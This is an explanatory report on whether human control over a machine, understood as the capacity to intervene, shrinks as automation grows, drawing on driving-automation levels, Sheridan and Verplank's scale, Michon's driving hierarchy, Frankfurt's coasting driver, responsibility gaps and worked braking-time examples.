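# Control as the capacity to intervene, and why it seems to shrink as automation grows

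## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Philosophers, engineers, psychologists and lawyers study what it takes for a person to control a machine that works without constant handling, and what happens to safety and blame when nobody controls it. One answer to the first question, close to common sense, is that people control a machine to the extent that they can act on it and change what it does. Automation hands the acting over to the machine, so people seem to lose some control with every task they hand over, and nobody seems to control a fully automated machine. Much of the writing concerns cars, which now come with very different amounts of automation and in which mistakes can kill people.

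### One trip in three cars

A commuter travels from her house to her office every weekday. The half-hour trip includes some suburban streets, a stretch of motorway and a zebra crossing just before the office car park.

The driver of the manual car controls it because she does everything herself. She steers, brakes, picks her lane and stops at the crossing when someone steps onto it.

A supervised car steers itself and keeps its own speed while a woman in the driver's seat watches the road. On most mornings she touches nothing between joining the motorway and leaving it. Officially she is still driving. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the education campaign PAVE, tells users of such features that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online explanation of the industry's terms, bases the answer on whether she has to pay attention.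 She can also take over whenever she likes. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) notes that in cars of this type, a touch on the wheel or the pedals returns direct control to the driver. But software moves the car for most of the trip, and she does not have control during that time if "control" means steering.

The third car has no pedals and no steering wheel. She types in an address, sits down and reads the newspaper. She can change the destination on the way, but she cannot brake or steer. Her car has no stop button, although a manufacturer could fit one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio compare this position to that of a passenger on a train, in a bus or in a taxi, who plans to reach a certain place at a certain time but does not choose the route or the speed. Unlike a bus, though, this car has no driver. Either nobody controls it, or the software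 does, or people outside the car do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of drivers in partially automated cars, lists the driver, government, regulatory bodies and manufacturers as possible holders of control, but the last three cannot brake for the pedestrian at the zebra crossing.

### Control, intervention and automation

SAE International is the engineering society whose vocabulary the car industry uses. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) strongly discourages asking who "has control", because the word "control" has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and because "the driver does not have control" can wrongly suggest that all human authority has gone. The warning is fair, but it is also a reason to define the word, since the puzzle about the three cars is hard to state without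 it.

In the broadest sense, control is influence over a system, which is how *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses the term. This definition covers even a passer-by who influences the commuter's car by distracting her. A narrower and more familiar idea, which this report calls the interventionist conception of control, is that someone controls a system to the extent that they can causally intervene on its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and colleagues find something like it in the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic, which define control by whether one operator can directly steer the vehicle. It also seems to lie behind a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024).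 Wiener told people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". He assumed that interference is the normal remedy when a machine goes wrong.

"Interventionist" is a descriptive label for a conception of control that many authors assume without naming. Philosophers of causation use "interventionism" for a different theory, which James Woodward did most to develop. It holds that one thing causes another if a suitable manipulation of the first would change the second, even if nobody can carry out the manipulation. On this theory, the Moon causes the tides because the tides would change if something moved the Moon, although no one can move the Moon or control the tides. A person can accept either the theory of causation or the conception of control and reject the other.

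An intervention is an act that changes what a system would otherwise have done. Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, use the word more narrowly, for acts that alter a process which normally runs without any interaction. Their example is a car that finds its own parking space after its owner has got out. The owner has to intervene only to keep it away from a particular spot. On the wider definition, the commuter in the manual car also intervenes constantly, because the car would leave the road at the first bend if she didn't steer.

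The interventionist conception concerns the ability to intervene, whether or not a person uses it. On a quiet morning in the supervised car, the commuter does not intervene once on the motorway. She still has a good deal of control, because the wheel is in front of her and her eyes are on the road, though a count of her interventions would suggest she had none. This standing ability to stop or replace what an automated system is doing is called an override.

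British law makes the same distinction. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in an automated vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it. Parliament left the provisions on this role to come into force later. In the Act, "control" means control of the vehicle's motion, so a user-in-charge has no control in the statutory sense while the automation is running, but may have plenty in the interventionist sense.

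How much control a driver has depends on more than having pedals. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people must recognise in time that they need to intervene, and be able to start soon enough for the intervention to take effect. A commuter who has fallen asleep at the wheel of the supervised car still has a brake pedal under her foot, but she can't intervene while she is asleep.

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine that does it without that person's continuing input. SAE International defines driving automation more specifically, as hardware and software performing part or all of the driving task "on a sustained basis". Automatic emergency braking does not count because it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. SAE also excludes deciding where and when to travel from the driving task, following the psychologist John Michon's division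 of driving into levels. A car can therefore be fully automated, in the industry's sense, while a person still decides where it goes.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. The names below come from the 2021 edition of its taxonomy, and the descriptions largely follow *Levels of Automation*, by the US road-safety agency NHTSA.

- Level 0, no driving automation: the person drives, and the car at most gives warnings or steps in briefly in an emergency.
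- Level 1, driver assistance: the car continuously handles either steering or speed, and the person does the rest.
- Level 2, partial driving automation: the car handles both, and the person watches and remains fully responsible for driving.
- Level 3, conditional driving automation: the car drives, and the person must be available to take over on request.
- Level 4, high driving automation: the car drives without needing anyone to take over, but only within a limited area or set of conditions.
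- Level 5, full driving automation: the car does this under all conditions that a human driver could manage.

The commuter's manual car is at level 0 and her supervised car at level 2. The car without pedals is at level 4 if it works only in her city, and at level 5 if it works everywhere.

According to SAE International's notes, the level numbers name different divisions of labour, and a higher number does not imply a better or more sophisticated system. A level also reflects the role the designers expect a person to play, whatever that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still officially the person ready to take over. Two people in identical cars at the same level can therefore differ completely in their ability to intervene. For these reasons, the list is not a reliable scale of lost control.

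### Three versions of the inverse relation

The inverse relation is the claim that the more a system is automated, the less control people have over it. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) cite it as an old adage, "more control, less automation", in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. They connect it with a worry among large technology companies that keeping drivers involved will hold back innovation. People who repeat the adage may mean any of the following.

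1. (Definition) Control and automation are opposites by definition.
2. (Fact) Automation removes people's ability to intervene, as a matter of fact.
3. (Value) Automation removes every kind of control worth having.

Whether the definitional thesis is true depends entirely on what "control" means. If controlling a car means doing the driving oneself, the thesis is true, because the commuter gives up control the moment she lets the supervised car steer. But that leaves open whether she has lost anything that matters. On the interventionist conception, the thesis does not follow, because a machine can do a task without a person's continuing input while that person keeps the power to step in. Abbink and colleagues make a related point about the law. They argue that a court cannot declare someone to be in control just because it would like to hold that person accountable, and that it needs an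 independent criterion. Anyone who would like to declare that control has ended should also have one.

The factual thesis needs evidence, and it can be true of one machine and false of another. It is plainly true of the car without pedals, because the manufacturer has removed the means of intervening. The supervised car is a harder case because it still has an override, but the commuter may be unable to use it after twenty minutes with nothing to do. A person also does not necessarily lose whatever control the machine gains. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, discuss a long-running debate over whether people and automation should trade tasks or share them. When they trade, only one of them steers at any given time, but when they share, both steer together, and it is much less obvious that the driver has given up any control.

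The value thesis is by far the most ambitious. It covers every relation that the person in the seat, the manufacturer and the regulator might have to the machine, including relations that involve no intervening. It doesn't follow from the factual thesis without the further premise that the ability to intervene is the only control worth having, which some philosophers deny. Mecacci and colleagues call the dichotomy between automated control and human control a false one, and defend a kind of control that is "not grounded on a direct causal intervention". Their work grew out of TU Delft's research project *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems*, whose hypothesis was that more automation does not necessarily entail less human control. "Meaningful human control" is the usual name for human control that would keep a machine safe and keep someone responsible for what it does.

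### What depends on it

If the value thesis is true, people have to choose between the benefits of automation and having someone who is responsible for what the machines do. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect the benefits to include fewer crashes, less congestion and lower fuel use, and Abbink and colleagues add the end of drunk driving.

An automated car that needs supervision gives up much of what people wanted from automation, because a commuter who must be ready to grab the wheel cannot read the newspaper. In a white paper, TU Delft researchers say the current arrangement, in which the driver is always responsible and must intervene immediately if necessary, may be sufficient for now but is not a long-term solution.

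A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias set out the problem in 2004, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise the argument. To blame someone fairly for a bad outcome, one has to show that they had some ability to predict and control it. Machines that learn make both very difficult, so they may do harm for which nobody is to blame, even though people built them, sold them and switched them on. Robert Sparrow raised the same concern about autonomous weapons in 2007.

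Suppose the car without pedals hits and kills a pedestrian at the zebra crossing. The commuter was reading and could not have braked. The engineers did not write a rule that made the car drive on, and may have had no way to foresee that it would. The regulator approved the model on the evidence available. The commuter, the engineers and the regulator each have a decent excuse.

Definitions of the responsibility gap differ. Santoni de Sio and colleagues include cases in which responsibility is merely difficult to attribute. *Reasons for meaningful human control* uses a stricter definition, under which a gap exists only when no moral agent is responsible. A good investigation can resolve difficulties of attribution, but it cannot identify a responsible agent if there is none.

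A responsibility gap can also exist when someone is convicted. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the system did not brake in time and the human operator did not intervene. According to Abbink and colleagues, only the operator was found liable, although the US National Transportation Safety Board named the company's inadequate safety culture as a key cause and the Arizona regulator arguably bore some responsibility. On the interventionist conception, the operator is the obvious person to blame because the operator had an override. Mecacci and colleagues fear that manufacturers will exploit this by writing contracts that oblige users to monitor the car constantly. Users can hardly do that, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing.

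Santoni de Sio and colleagues adopt a 2021 classification of four kinds of responsibility gap, only one of which concerns blame. That one is the gap in culpability. The second is in moral accountability, when people cannot understand or explain the behaviour of a system they belong to. The third is in public accountability, when officials cannot explain that behaviour to the public bodies they answer to. The fourth is in active responsibility, when people cannot meet their obligations to prevent harm. A law that makes the manufacturer pay compensation would help the victim's family but could leave all four gaps open.

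Santoni de Sio and colleagues cite Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, and Daniel Tigard, among those who argue that responsibility gaps do not exist, are not relevant or are not new. Abbink and colleagues take these gaps seriously but hold that relaxing human control need not produce one. Being able to intervene also does not always make a person responsible. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act*, a user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, even though this person is in a position to take over. With some exceptions, that immunity lasts until the vehicle has issued a demand to take over and the time allowed for responding has run out.

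## 1978 to 1985: Levels of automation and Michon's three levels of driving

Engineers were ranking machines by how much of a job they take over long before cars could steer themselves. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, and especially of the mechanical arms and sensors they carry. A person on a ship can move an arm on the seabed directly or leave some or all of the work to a computer. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two MIT researchers proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

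### Ten levels on one line

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce the scale. In paraphrase, it runs as follows.

1. The human does everything except the final execution, which the computer performs.
2. The computer helps to work out the options.
3. The computer also recommends an option, which the human is free to ignore.
4. The computer picks an action, and the human decides whether to do it.
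5. The computer picks an action and performs it if the human approves.
6. The computer picks an action and gives the human plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to mention it.

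Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a shorter version in 2000. At its top level, the computer acts autonomously and ignores the human.

The operator has less say at higher levels, but what she loses varies from step to step. At level 5 the computer acts only if she approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless she objects, so if she steps away, the arm moves at level 6 but not at level 5. From level 7 on she cannot stop the action, because she learns of it afterwards or not at all. On the interventionist conception, levels 7, 8 and 9 therefore leave her with equally little control over that action. They differ in how much she finds out, which affects whether she can step in next time.

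According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Sheridan and Verplank arrived at the levels by assigning five functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to the human or the computer. With two options for each function, there are thirty-two possible combinations. Many of these would make little sense, and even the sensible ones may not fall into a single order from least to most automated.

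Endsley and Kaber's own taxonomy also has ten levels, but the human's role does not shrink steadily as the levels rise. They divide the work into monitoring a system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At level 7, the computer generates the options and a human selects one. At level 8, the computer selects, but the human again helps to generate the options. An operator who moves from level 7 to level 8 stops selecting options but regains a part in generating them, so it is hard to say whether she has more control or less.

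On the 1978 scale, control falls as automation rises because Sheridan and Verplank built the scale by moving functions from the human to the computer. This is the definitional thesis, with "control" meaning the human's share of the work. The scale is not evidence that real operators lose the ability to intervene.

Tsamados and colleagues report that the scale is still popular as a concept but has lost relevance even among its original authors. They also complain that nobody offers proper guidance on adapting it to different settings. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design.

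The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has a more basic objection: in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it allows only for cases where more automation means less human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, and urges designers to aim high on both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still describes the single line as the traditional view, but adopts Shneiderman's axes instead. It warns that over-automation, where automation is high and human control is low, and over-control, where human control is high and automation is low, each have their own risks.

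If control means the share of the work a person does, no machine can combine high control with high automation, even if the two are plotted on separate axes. Shneiderman therefore needs a kind of control that a person can keep while the computer does the work.

On the 1978 scale, the computer decides whether the job should be done only at level 10. Up to level 9, a person has presumably decided, for example, that a valve on the seabed should be closed, and the computer works towards that person's goal even if it reports nothing. Sheridan's strict definition of supervisory control, which Tsamados and colleagues quote, divides the work in the same way. A human sets subgoals from time to time, and the computer runs the continuous cycle of sensing and acting that achieves them. The scale has no separate place for setting goals, but John Michon's account of driving does.

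### Michon's hierarchy of driving tasks

Michon was a professor of psychology at the University of Groningen. In a 1985 chapter, *A critical view of driver behavior models*, he complained that research on drivers had run short of new ideas. He did not think a lack of money fully explained this, and suspected that the lack of ideas might have caused the lack of money. Psychologists in other fields had spent fifteen years studying how people represent and process information, and he thought driving researchers had hardly noticed.

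Michon and Kuiken (1992), in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, look back at the driver models that disappointed Michon. The servo-control models of the mid-1960s treated a driver as a device that detects and corrects errors, rather like a thermostat. They predicted lane keeping and car following fairly precisely under ideal conditions, but they could not adapt. Some modellers added a switch that reset the model when, for example, a dry road turned icy. Michon and Kuiken count this as an early attempt at cognitive modelling, though still not a theory of what drivers do. Modellers could also use a 1970 task analysis by McKnight and Adams, which split driving into some 1,700 subtasks. Michon admired it as a nearly complete inventory, but it did not explain how a driver gets from one subtask to the next.

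Michon proposed instead to write driving down as rules that a computer could run, each with a condition and an action. One rule might be that the commuter overtakes if the car in front is slow and the next lane is clear. By 1987 he was proposing a robot driver that would pass its driving test in 2000. He and Kuiken later admitted that the proposal was "somewhat exalted and farfetched" and that most experts on driver behaviour had not believed in it.

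Michon's 1985 chapter divides driving into three levels. At the strategic level, a driver plans the trip, including the route, how long it will take and how much it will cost. At the tactical level, she chooses manoeuvres that suit the traffic around her, such as overtaking, turning or pulling into a gap. At the operational level, she steers, brakes and changes gear, mostly without thinking about it. Michon gave the time scale as milliseconds for the operational level, seconds for the tactical level and "long" for the strategic level.

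A decision at a higher level limits what makes sense lower down. Suppose the commuter plans to leave the motorway at the next junction. She then has to get into the exit lane in time, but she can decide at the time whether to move across in front of a lorry or behind it. If she goes behind it, she has to slow down a little and turn the wheel by roughly the right amount.

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which compares models of driver behaviour at a busy junction, describes Michon's hierarchy as "three levels of control". It also notes that the planning software in autonomous vehicles has a similar structure. A route planner passes its plan to a behaviour planner, which sets up the manoeuvres. A trajectory planner then works out the path, and a controller makes the vehicle follow it. The hierarchy can therefore describe driving done by a person,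 by a program or divided between them.

Michon himself used the word "control" more narrowly, for one of his three levels. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau (2003), in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, give the levels as strategic (planning), tactical (manoeuvring) and operational (control). Michon and Kuiken likewise speak of planning and navigation, manoeuvring, and vehicle control. In this vocabulary, a driver who switches on a system that steers and brakes has handed over "control" even if she still chooses the route and every lane change. The word refers only to the level of the task the machine has taken over, not to who is in charge. Michon's hierarchy classifies what drivers do without defining what it is for a person to control a machine.

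Michon came closer to that subject in his work on driver support. Generic Intelligent Driver Support (GIDS) was a project to build an electronic co-driver, part of a research programme that the European Communities started in 1988. Its designers stored a range of acceptable values for each traffic situation the system was meant to handle. The system did nothing while the driver stayed within that range. If she strayed outside it, the system might beep, speak, stiffen the accelerator pedal or twist the steering wheel slightly.

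Michon and Kuiken list nine kinds of support in order of how much control the co-driver takes. The list runs from making things easier to see, through warnings, advice, instruction and intervention (such as a speed limiter), to cooperative driving and robot driving. This is much like Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But Michon and Kuiken also say that each level of the driving task needs its own support, and they plan a navigation system for the first level, collision avoidance for manoeuvres, and separate functions for speed and heading. A car built this way could do a great deal at one level and only give advice at another, so a single number on such a scale would describe it badly.

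As a rule, GIDS was not to intervene or take control. The designers allowed support "close to intervention" only for elementary actions such as steering and braking, which often need a response too fast to wait for advice. Michon recalls in *Traffic and Safety* that the reviewers' one important criticism was that the project might be ten years ahead of its time.

### A passenger who picks the destination

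Michon did not define control, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw a definition from his work. They concede that it is unclear how far his levels of performance correspond to a general notion of control, but they think it reasonable to treat all three as modes of control. In their paraphrase of Michon, a system is under an agent's control if, and to the extent that, its behaviour responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. On this definition, the agent loses control once the system no longer responds at any of these levels.

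Because of the "or" in this definition, the commuter in the car without pedals has some control over it. She doesn't steer or choose manoeuvres, but the car responds to her choice of destination. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) divides the work in the same way, assigning strategic tasks to the user and tactical and operational tasks to the automation. It treats the strategic tasks as the user's even when software plans the trip, provided the user has defined the objectives.

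The inverse relation follows directly only if control means the operational level alone. The commuter then loses some control as the car takes over each part of the steering and braking, and has none once it does all of both. If all three levels count, she keeps some control even at full automation. She probably has less than the driver of the manual car, who has control at every level. But the paraphrase gives no weights for the levels, and a car that never misses the exit may respond to her plans better than she does when she is tired.

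Someone who defines control as the capacity to intervene can accept all three of Michon's levels, as long as they don't assume that intervening means grabbing the wheel. If the commuter types in a new address halfway to work, she changes what the car would otherwise have done, and so intervenes at the strategic level.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend the definition that they draw from Michon. They call it "lowly demanding", because it may count people as in control when they hold "very loose reins". An automated car carries out a passenger's general plan through processes that she neither understands nor controls. It might get the commuter to her office on time but pass a school much faster than she would ever have driven. Because the car responded to her plan, she was in control to some extent by this definition, and anyone who relied on it might miss the danger.

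They also worry about responsibility. The definition applies to software as well as to people, so a driving system has operational control of a car as long as the car does what the software commands. If the car without pedals hits the pedestrian at the zebra crossing, the definition counts both the commuter and the program as controllers. But the commuter chose only the destination, and a program cannot bear moral or legal responsibility.

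Part of this complaint is fairly easy to answer. People can specify the level at which someone has control. If they say that the commuter controls where the car goes but not whether it brakes, they are unlikely to mistake her for a driver. But specifying the level doesn't make anyone answerable for the braking. To address that problem, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn to meaningful human control, and in developing the concept they relate Michon's levels to different kinds of reasons for acting.

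### Four loops at once

Hollnagel and colleagues object to Michon's remark that a comprehensive model of driving needs a structure that "enables control to switch from one level to the other". They take this to imply that control operates at only one level at a time, whereas a driver can hold her position in the lane, overtake someone, and keep an eye on the fuel gauge and the expected time of arrival all at once.

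The observation about drivers is surely right, but Michon may not have denied it. His remark is about the flow of information in a model of the driver. He seems to use "control" in the computing sense, where it passes from one part of a program to another, and he may only have meant that a driver's attention moves between levels while her hands keep steering. Either way, the later paraphrase by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio avoids the problem, because a car can respond to a person's plans and to steering at the same time, whether she or the software is steering.

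Hollnagel and colleagues' alternative model came out of a project at the carmaker Saab. They treat the driver and the car as one controller, the "joint driver-vehicle system", because modern cars contain automated functions that sometimes take over and others that run in the background alongside the driver. A model of the driver alone therefore leaves out part of what controls the car. The joint system runs four control loops at the same time. In each loop, the system acts towards a goal, takes in the result and acts again.

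| Loop | What happens in it | Typical duration | Scope for automation, as judged in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Setting the destination and the criteria for the drive | Minutes, mostly before the trip | Low |
| Monitoring | Watching the car, traffic, signs and hazards, and making plans | Ten minutes to the whole trip | Low |
| Regulating | Setting a target speed and a position relative to other traffic | One second to one minute | Medium |
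| Tracking | Holding the speed, the distance and the place in the lane | Under a second, repeated continuously | High |

"Tracking" here means keeping to a speed or a lane. It is unrelated to the philosophers' condition of the same name, which concerns human reasons.

Goals generally pass down from targeting towards tracking, and feedback usually passes up. This lets Hollnagel and colleagues follow a disturbance from one loop to another. If the commuter hears on the way that her first meeting starts early, the new arrival time changes her plans, and she may start to take riskier gaps in the traffic. A disturbance can also begin at the bottom, as when an active safety system suddenly activates. This affects the tracking loop first, then regulating, and also monitoring if the disturbance is large enough.

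Unlike Michon, Hollnagel and colleagues define being in control. The joint system is in control of a situation if no unexpected conditions arise, or if it can avoid the unwanted outcomes of those that do. Taken literally, the first half is too generous. A commuter who falls asleep in the supervised car on an empty motorway meets nothing unexpected, so the definition would count her and the car as in control when they may only have been lucky. Hollnagel and colleagues then explain that the joint system must be able to prevent unexpected conditions, which is a better test because a lucky escape does not show that ability.

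For Hollnagel and colleagues, effective control requires the joint system to be in control in all four loops at once, whereas the paraphrase of Michon requires control at only one of three levels. The commuter in the car without pedals would fail this stricter test on her own, because she only sets the destination. But Hollnagel and colleagues apply the test to her and the car together, so the joint system passes if the software does the monitoring, regulating and tracking well.

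On this model, automation need not reduce control. A task that moves from the driver to the car stays inside the joint system, and if the car holds its lane better than a tired driver would, the joint system has more control than before. Someone who believes in the inverse relation can fairly answer that their claim was about how much control people have, and that a joint system could be in perfect control while the person in it reads the newspaper. Saab's engineers had good reason to study the driver and the car together, because they wanted to know how a new support function would affect the driving. But a court that has to decide who is to blame for a death at a zebra crossing must consider the driver separately from the car.

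## How control by intervention comes to fall as automation rises

Anyone who considers the driver separately from her car will probably think that she loses whatever control the car gains. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, describes this as a seemingly inevitable zero-sum game between autonomy and human control, but thinks a different understanding of control can avoid this conclusion. On more ordinary understandings, there are two easily confused arguments for it, one valid but nearly trivial and another that involves a substantial claim about people and machines.

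### Control as a share of the work

Suppose driving consists of ten functions, such as steering, braking, indicating and watching for pedestrians. On one definition, a person's control is the share of these functions that she performs through her own continuing input. If the machine performs *a* of the ten, her share is 1 − *a*/10. The driver of the manual car scores 1. If the supervised car performs six functions, its driver scores 0.4. The commuter in the car without pedals scores 0, because the car performs all ten.

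The inverse relation is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. More automation means a higher *a*, and a higher *a* means a lower score. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation works in much the same way. Someone who already knows which functions the machine performs learns nothing new from the score.

Counting steering more heavily than indicating changes how much control the driver loses at each step, but she still loses some each time as long as every weight is positive. The result is the same with a different list of functions. Shneiderman mentions a later refinement that divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A driver's share of these four stages also falls whenever the machine takes one over.

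The definition gives odd results when a machine does something that no driver ever did. Suppose an engineer adds an eleventh function, checking the pressure in every tyre once a second. The driver of the manual car still does all ten of her old jobs, but her share falls from 10/10 to 10/11. By this definition she has lost about nine per cent of her control, although she can still do everything she could before.

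It also gives drivers of very different cars the same score. Two cars might each perform all ten functions, but one has a brake pedal with an alert driver's foot just above it, and the other has no pedals. Both drivers score 0, although only the first could save a pedestrian the software had failed to detect. The interventionist conception explains this difference because it counts what a person can do as well as what she is doing.

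### Drivers who do nothing

In 1978 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill, moved by gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he may never touch the controls. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and "in a position to do so more or less effectively". Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, concludes from the passage that guidance requires being able to intervene but not actually intervening.

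Frankfurt argued that a bodily movement is an action when the person guides it while it is happening, though he was not writing about machines. Carter repeats his example of pupils that dilate when the light fades. The movement has a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, but it is not an action because the person does not guide it. Philosophers still disagree about this theory. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends an account of action built on Frankfurt's idea, while *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in the versions proposed so far. The dispute matters little for cars, since a person can agree that the coasting driver controls his car without accepting any particular theory of action.

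The words "more or less" in Frankfurt's description matter because the ability to intervene comes in degrees. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* warns that coasting in neutral or with the clutch down can reduce a driver's control. The engine no longer helps slow the car, and the steering responds differently, particularly on bends. Frankfurt's driver may therefore have less control than he would in gear, even though he has handed no task to a machine.

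Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, has a similar idea about human motives. He supposes that people mostly follow custom or habit without thinking about their own interests. But if following custom is about to seriously harm someone's interests, "alarm bells" ring, and she leaves the automatic pilot and starts to weigh her personal gains and losses. Until then, self-interest is a standby cause, which does not produce her behaviour but would take over if that behaviour began to harm her. Pettit calls this virtual control.

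Pettit illustrates what a standby cause can explain with a ball rolling in a straight line between posts that it never touches. The posts explain why the ball would have kept to roughly the same line if something had pushed it sideways, but not why it actually rolls straight. An attentive commuter in the supervised car is like the posts on a morning when nothing goes wrong. The software explains why the car stayed in its lane, while her supervision explains why it would have stayed there even if the software had stopped detecting the white lines.

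The comparison also shows how a human override can fail. Unlike the posts, which are always in position and do not have to notice the ball, a person has to notice a problem before intervening. Pettit therefore accepts that his own theory needs two further claims: that there are signals that could set off the alarm, and that people generally respond to them. He defends the second by appealing to a very long tradition of thought about human selfishness, but no comparable tradition supports the claim that commuters will respond to a signal to brake.

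Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, objects that some of Pettit's standby causes seem to be at work all the time. In one of Pettit's examples, a golfer thinks about what her club does for her career only when it raises its fees and she reconsiders her membership. Hindriks replies that golfers often compare fees before they join, so self-interest was probably involved from the start. Similarly, a good supervisor is always at work. A commuter supervising her car keeps watching the road and deciding to leave the wheel alone all the way to work, and if she stops because nothing ever seems to happen, she is no longer on standby.

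Gravity is also easier to supervise than software. Frankfurt's driver knows roughly how his car will move down the hill over the next hundred metres, but the commuter may have no idea that her car's software is about to misclassify a shadow as a lorry.

### The missing premises

If control is the capacity to intervene, an override can preserve it no matter how many of the ten functions the car performs. Deriving an inverse relation between control and automation therefore requires a longer argument, such as this one.

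1. A person controls a machine to the extent that she can intervene on what it does.
2. To intervene effectively, she needs enough time, attention, skill, information and authority.
3. As the machine takes over more of a task, she has less of at least one of these, and nothing else about the automation makes up for the loss.
4. Therefore, the more of the task the machine takes over, the less control she has.

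The first premise is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. The third is an empirical claim and the most open to dispute. Its last clause is easy to overlook, but it matters because automation might reduce a driver's attention and also improve her brakes so much that she ends up with more control than before.

### Less than two seconds to brake

Time is the easiest of these conditions to quantify. Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when an obstacle appears 120 metres ahead, and that its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 30²/(2 × 7), which is about 64 metres. The car can therefore travel about 56 metres, which takes about 1.9 seconds, before braking has to start. If the driver takes longer than that to brake, she will hit the obstacle unless she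 can steer around it.

| Time before she brakes | Distance the car has travelled by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 metres | Stops about 26 metres short |
| 2 seconds | 60 metres | Hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 metres | Hits it at about 79 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 metres | Hits it at 108 km/h |

These reaction times are assumptions, although experimenters have measured how long real drivers take. Three drivers may have the same pedal, the same right to press it and the same software, but differ in how quickly they react. The one who needs one second can prevent the crash, the one who needs two can only make it much less severe, and the one who needs four starts to brake at the moment of impact. This is another reason to think of control as a matter of degree.

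Suppose that people need one second to react when they are driving and four when they are supervising. Automation would then have taken away all the supervisor's control over this crash, as the third premise implies. But the result also depends on the rest of the design. At 20 metres per second the car brakes to a stop in about 29 metres, so even a driver who takes four seconds to react stops about 11 metres short of the obstacle. Or the car could keep its speed and warn her earlier. She needs about 184 metres to react and stop, so she would be safe if the sensors detected the obstacle at 200 metres and the car warned her at once. A manufacturer who adds automation can also choose a lower speed or a better sensor.

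Some machines act too fast for any warning to come early enough. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, which would make the traders' authority over them meaningless. Shneiderman notes that such crashes have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but adds that market managers with good logs can often repair the damage. How much the lack of time matters therefore depends partly on whether anyone can undo the result. It matters more for a collision than for a trade that an exchange may be able to cancel the next morning.

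### Overrides that people cannot use

A person with plenty of time to intervene still has to be paying attention. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people now rely on too many automated systems to monitor them all, and mention the decentralised electricity grid as an example. This supports the inverse relation even if every system has an excellent override and a person could supervise any one of them, because she could not stand ready to use all the overrides at once. As more tasks become automatic, her attention has to cover more machines.

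Herrmann and colleagues propose giving people timely alarms instead of expecting them to supervise continuously. Alarms can also fail, and the researchers report that truck drivers frequently switch off their emergency braking systems because of false warnings. The researchers would prefer an override that lasts only a limited time, so that a driver tired of the warnings cannot disable the system permanently.

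A lack of information can make an override useless even to an alert operator. According to Shneiderman, the designers of an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX believed that it could not fail, so the user manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. Two of these aircraft crashed. Pilots who do not know that a system exists can hardly identify it as the cause of what the aircraft is doing. Herrmann and colleagues add that people need to see whether their intervention has begun and what effect it is having.

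Automation can also reduce control more slowly, as people lose skills they no longer practice. Shneiderman lists this loss among the problems his own proposals leave unsolved, since people may need those skills when the automation fails. A driver who has not braked hard for ten years still has a brake pedal and may still react within a second, but she may press it too gently.

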